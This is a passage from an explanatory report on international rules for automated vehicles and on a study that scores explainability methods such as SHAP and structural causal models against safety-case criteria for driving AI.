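There are two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185, still a draft, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

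Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a treaty whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), member countries should start writing some or all of such a regulation into national law, and a country that decides it cannot must tell the forum why.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* has set the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. China published a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026. New vehicle types must comply with it from 1 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an index of vehicle regulations.

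### A safety case instead of fixed tests

Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the management system, the safety case and monitoring, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. The manufacturer uses it to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and an authority reviews it.

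For the stop-sign classifier, the manufacturer might claim that the car recognises stop signs on every kind of street in its operational design domain. It could argue that the test photographs cover all those streets and that the classifier relies on the sign itself. To support the second point, engineers could paint the trees out of several thousand photographs and report how often the label changed.

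An explanation can therefore strengthen a safety case even if no rule requires one. The outlines of the UN rules from UN News, NHTSA and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) list tests, documents and monitoring, but no explanations of single decisions. A manufacturer might be able to base the same claim on error counts alone. But Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, notes that authorities could require demonstrations, audits or more tests. An authority that doubted the claim about stop signs could presumably ask the manufacturer to run the test without the trees.

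Under draft guidance on the rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the stored data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard. Investigators can partly reconstruct why a car acted as it did if it stores labels and predicted paths, like those from the Tempe crash, but speeds and brake pressures show only what the car did.

Under the draft guidance, manufacturers should also explain how they apply the benchmark of a competent and careful driver. They would be explaining the safety case rather than the software. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

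### Objections from the car industry

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, supported the global regulation but told NHTSA that several requirements were too vague or too absolute for US law. US safety standards must be objective and measurable so that manufacturers can check their own compliance. The Alliance argued that nobody has yet defined how to measure a competent and careful driver.

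The Alliance also objected to a draft provision that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions", and preferred to prohibit unreasonable risk. Sensors can be obscured, other people behave unpredictably, and a car needs some distance to stop.

Enforcing the provision would require explanations, because someone would have to decide whether the driving caused the collision. That depends on what would have happened if the car had driven differently, which recorded data alone could not settle. As with the two arsonists, several road users may each have done enough to cause the collision.

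The Alliance made a similar objection to the requirement that the system comply with traffic rules. It considered American traffic laws unsuitable for a federal standard because they vary between states and cities and often call for judgement. This objection is fair for some laws but weaker for the duty to stop for a school bus, which exists in every state and which Waymo's cars repeatedly violated.

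The Alliance also thought the thresholds for reporting incidents were too broad. One is whether anyone needed medical attention, which might include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. Another is whether a vehicle had to be towed, but even minor sensor damage can immobilise an automated car. Thresholds based only on injury and damage would be too narrow in one respect, because they would not cover a car that drives past a school bus without hitting anyone.

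The Alliance also objected that safety cases and management systems regulate a company's internal processes instead of the vehicle's performance, and that outside review does not make the judgements less subjective. It wanted measurable performance tests. But a fixed set of tests can miss a spurious correlation in learned software. A safety case at least requires the manufacturer to explain why it expects the results to hold beyond the tests.

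### What the rules leave open

The UN forum's working groups have begun discussing additions. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, Japan is concerned that it is hard to see how these systems make decisions, to reproduce their behaviour, and to find the root cause of an accident. Japan suggested listing the issues, discussing whether such systems need their own requirements, and then amending the rules. The proposal suggests that the existing rules do not deal adequately with these systems.

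The Netherlands proposed an AI management system under which manufacturers would use organisational processes to control their data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. One stated advantage is that authorities would not have to renew approval for every model update. The manufacturer's own procedures would then have to ensure that engineers repeat the relevant tests after each update.

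The United Kingdom raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, so that a supplier would not need a new assessment for every model of car. It warned that information might then be withheld. The carmaker might hold the crash data while the supplier holds the software an investigator needs to explain them. The UK also found that Regulation No. 185 has no specific provisions for assessing some of its requirements.

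Monitoring may not involve explanations. The European Commission gave the working group results from a study of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the estimated time to a collision scored 0.832. Measures like these could show that a fleet had begun following other cars too closely after an update, but engineers would still have to find out why.

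Authorities also need to learn how to assess machine-learning software. According to a proposal to the forum, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, approval authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing AI development. The group formed to write guidance had only an unfinished draft by mid-2026. It requested an extension until June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026). Members have asked the group to cover bias in its catalogue of risks, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

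In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters for the update, including ones on safety cases, remote assistance and data recording, but none on explainability.

### How the EU AI Act reaches transport

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to requiring explanations. Developers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and build in automatic logging. But these requirements do not apply directly to most cars, aircraft, trains or marine equipment. Instead, the European Commission must take them into account when it writes technical rules under the laws on those products, which are listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I. Railway and shipping companies will therefore have to look for the requirements in future rail and marine rules.

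In July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's main deadlines. Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new date applies to safety components used to manage road traffic, which the Act counts as stand-alone high-risk systems. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions does not cover these components.

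Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI in products listed in Section A of the same annex. That section covers products such as toys and lifts, so the date does not apply to cars or airliners.

Orrick also notes that the Omnibus widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias in certain cases. This may help audits of pedestrian detectors, since comparing miss rates by skin tone requires labeling the skin tone of people in photographs.

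### Aviation: explanations for engineers and for crews

Aviation shows how the Act's requirements can enter sector law. In response to the Act, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. EASA published the proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the proposal's main elements, along with technical robustness, human oversight and the reduction of safety risks. Requirements would depend on an AI system's level of authority and its effect on safety.

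EASA's AI proposal sets out a general framework that aviation law does not yet refer to. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to each field of aviation.

An earlier EASA concept paper gives companies an idea of what to expect. It covers machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or works with them in a team (Level 2), and leaves more advanced automation for later. EASA can refer to the paper when it certifies a particular aircraft or system, although the paper is not definitive guidance.

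The concept paper covers explainability in two chapters. The chapter under AI assurance deals with development and the period after operations, when engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need to understand the model. The chapter under human factors deals with explanations given during operations to people such as pilots and air traffic controllers. The ship-docking researchers made a similar division between developers and seafarers.

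This is more useful than a general duty to explain, because the same explanation would rarely suit both groups. A pilot deciding whether to trust a taxiing aid has no time to study a pixel-by-pixel explanation like those from VeriX, but an engineer checking the aid does.

EASA also observes that aviation's high safety standards are pushing some applicants towards AI based on explicit knowledge and logic. So strict approval requirements can encourage companies to build the readable models that Rudin recommends, even if black boxes are still allowed.

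### What the road-vehicle standards count as evidence

A company that writes a safety case can use technical standards to decide what evidence it needs. ISO 26262 deals with technical faults in road vehicles, and ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI specifically. Priyadershi and colleagues studied all three, together with AMLAS, a guide to machine-learning safety from the University of York. The standards describe what the evidence should establish but do not prescribe an explanation method. On the researchers' reading, engineers have to do the following:

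- Under ISO 21448, they identify the conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, evaluate the risk, and distinguish known from unknown scenarios.
- Under ISO/PAS 8800, they analyse which errors the AI could make and which faults or functional insufficiencies lie behind them.
- They also check whether the datasets are complete and representative, and trace any shortcomings back to the requirements for the data.
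- Once the vehicle is in use, they monitor it for signs of danger and update the safety case.

ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a safety-related property in one of its annexes. It also lists counterfactual analysis and causal Bayesian networks among the techniques engineers can use.

For the stop-sign classifier, the analysis should produce the chain of causes from a street without trees to a car that fails to brake. SHAP would instead give one score each to the trees, the shape and the lettering. Those scores could help an engineer find the chain, but they do not contain it. Priyadershi and colleagues call this mismatch the evidence-type gap.

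### Scoring six types of explanation

The researchers turned the four publications into 19 criteria covering seven stages of safety work, from identifying hazards to investigating incidents. They then scored six types of method: SHAP, Grad-CAM, counterfactual explanations, natural-language explanations generated by driving models, causal tracing and structural causal models. A structural causal model combines a diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, with equations that an engineer can use to calculate what would happen if one variable had a different value.

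A method scored two points on a criterion if its type of output could in principle meet it, one if it could partly meet it, and zero if it could not. One criterion for hazard identification requires a causal path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. A structural causal model consists of such paths, so it scored two. A counterfactual explanation scored one because it shows only one path at a time, and SHAP, which produces a ranked list, scored zero.

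The other criteria for hazard identification are the size of the effect, control for confounding, and a list of triggering conditions. Confounding means that something else explains an apparent effect. For example, cars with their headlights on might brake late because it is dark, not because of the headlights. For incident investigation, the explanation has to locate the fault, separate the root cause from its symptoms, show whether the trigger was already known, and help engineers update the safety case.

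Over all 19 criteria, the results were:

| Method | Meets | Partly meets | Fails | Points out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Stated reason | 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

To compare causal methods with the rest at each stage, the researchers calculated

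lead = (best causal score − best non-causal score) / (2 × number of criteria)

Causal tracing and structural causal models counted as causal, and the other four methods did not. The researchers considered causal methods necessary wherever the lead was at least 30%, which happened at three stages:

| Stage | Criteria | Best causal score | Best non-causal score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 4 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 62% |
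| Incident investigation | 4 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Data management | 3 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 50% |

Causal methods tied with non-causal methods at three of the other four stages (safety requirements, verification and monitoring in operation) and did worse than stated reasons at the fourth, model development.

Researchers seldom use causal methods for this work. SHAP was the most common method in a review of 84 papers on explainable automated driving. Priyadershi and colleagues found no structural causal models or causal tracing at any stage in that review or in a second survey. They inferred this from the surveys' categories and did not check every paper.

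### How much depends on the reading

All three leads would stay above 30% if any single score changed by one step. The results depend more on how the researchers interpreted the standards. Where a standard calls for causal evidence, they took this to mean evidence about interventions and counterfactuals in Pearl's sense, but an engineer might read the same clause as calling only for a well-reasoned account of the failure. The researchers acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less.

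The researchers also wrote five of the criteria based on what the clauses imply, including two of the three for data management. If only the remaining data criterion counted, the lead would still be 50%, but it would rest on a single judgement. The researchers, who all work for NVIDIA, did all the scoring. They plan to have two or three outside raters repeat it without seeing the original scores, and have committed to downgrading any verdict those raters dispute.

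The scoring also covers each method separately, but engineers can combine them. SHAP might identify the trees as a factor, and a test with the trees painted out could measure their effect. An engineer could then write out the chain of causes from the street to the junction. Neither SHAP nor the test produces this chain, but together they might make it more credible to an assessor than an untested causal diagram.

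A method also gets full marks for producing the right type of output even if the content is wrong. A causal diagram with every arrow reversed would meet the criterion for a path of causes. Priyadershi and colleagues therefore describe the right type of output as necessary but not sufficient.

### A causal model tried on recorded drives

The researchers tried three of the methods on one of NVIDIA's vision-language-action models. They ran the model on 1,996 recorded driving clips, first with clean images and then with seven disturbances at several strengths, which gave 79,840 results. They measured how far each disturbance moved the planned path and repeated the analysis with ten different splits of the clips.

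The structural causal model linked brightness, darkness and noise to changes in the planned path in all ten splits. At the researchers' main setting, it never linked fog, motion blur, rain or a blocked sensor to such changes. A less strict statistical test added fog, but even the loosest setting left out the other three. Simply comparing the planned paths with and without each disturbance showed an effect for all seven disturbances.

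Priyadershi and colleagues built the diagram with a statistical test that works poorly for small effects and for variables that are zero in most of the data, and they attribute the missing links to this test. If they are right, another test might recover the links. But an engineer who relied on this diagram in a safety case would have concluded that rain did not affect the driving.

They added the disturbances to the images and left everything else in each clip the same, so the difference between the two paths measures the effect of an intervention on the model, the second of Pearl's levels. Their description of this simple comparison as correlational therefore understates what it shows. The comparison doesn't show the steps between the disturbance and the new path, which the causal diagram is supposed to add. Engineers could use the comparison to establish which conditions matter and then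 check whether a causal diagram agrees.

SHAP also had mixed results. The researchers applied it to a separate model that predicted how far the path would move, but this model explained only about 12% of the variation. SHAP ranked the disturbance among the five most important features in 52.9% of the silent failures they checked, in which the end of the path moved by more than a metre while the stated reason stayed the same.

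In one silent failure, the car was approaching a stop signal at low speed and the researchers had brightened the images. The path moved by 32 metres on their measure, more than twice the threshold for the worst quarter of cases. SHAP ranked brightness eighth. The causal model's diagnosis was a symptom further along the chain, although the test record included the disturbance.

After a real crash, investigators may have no such record and would have to infer the cause from the system's behaviour. When the researchers tried this, they identified the root cause correctly 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always choosing the most common cause.
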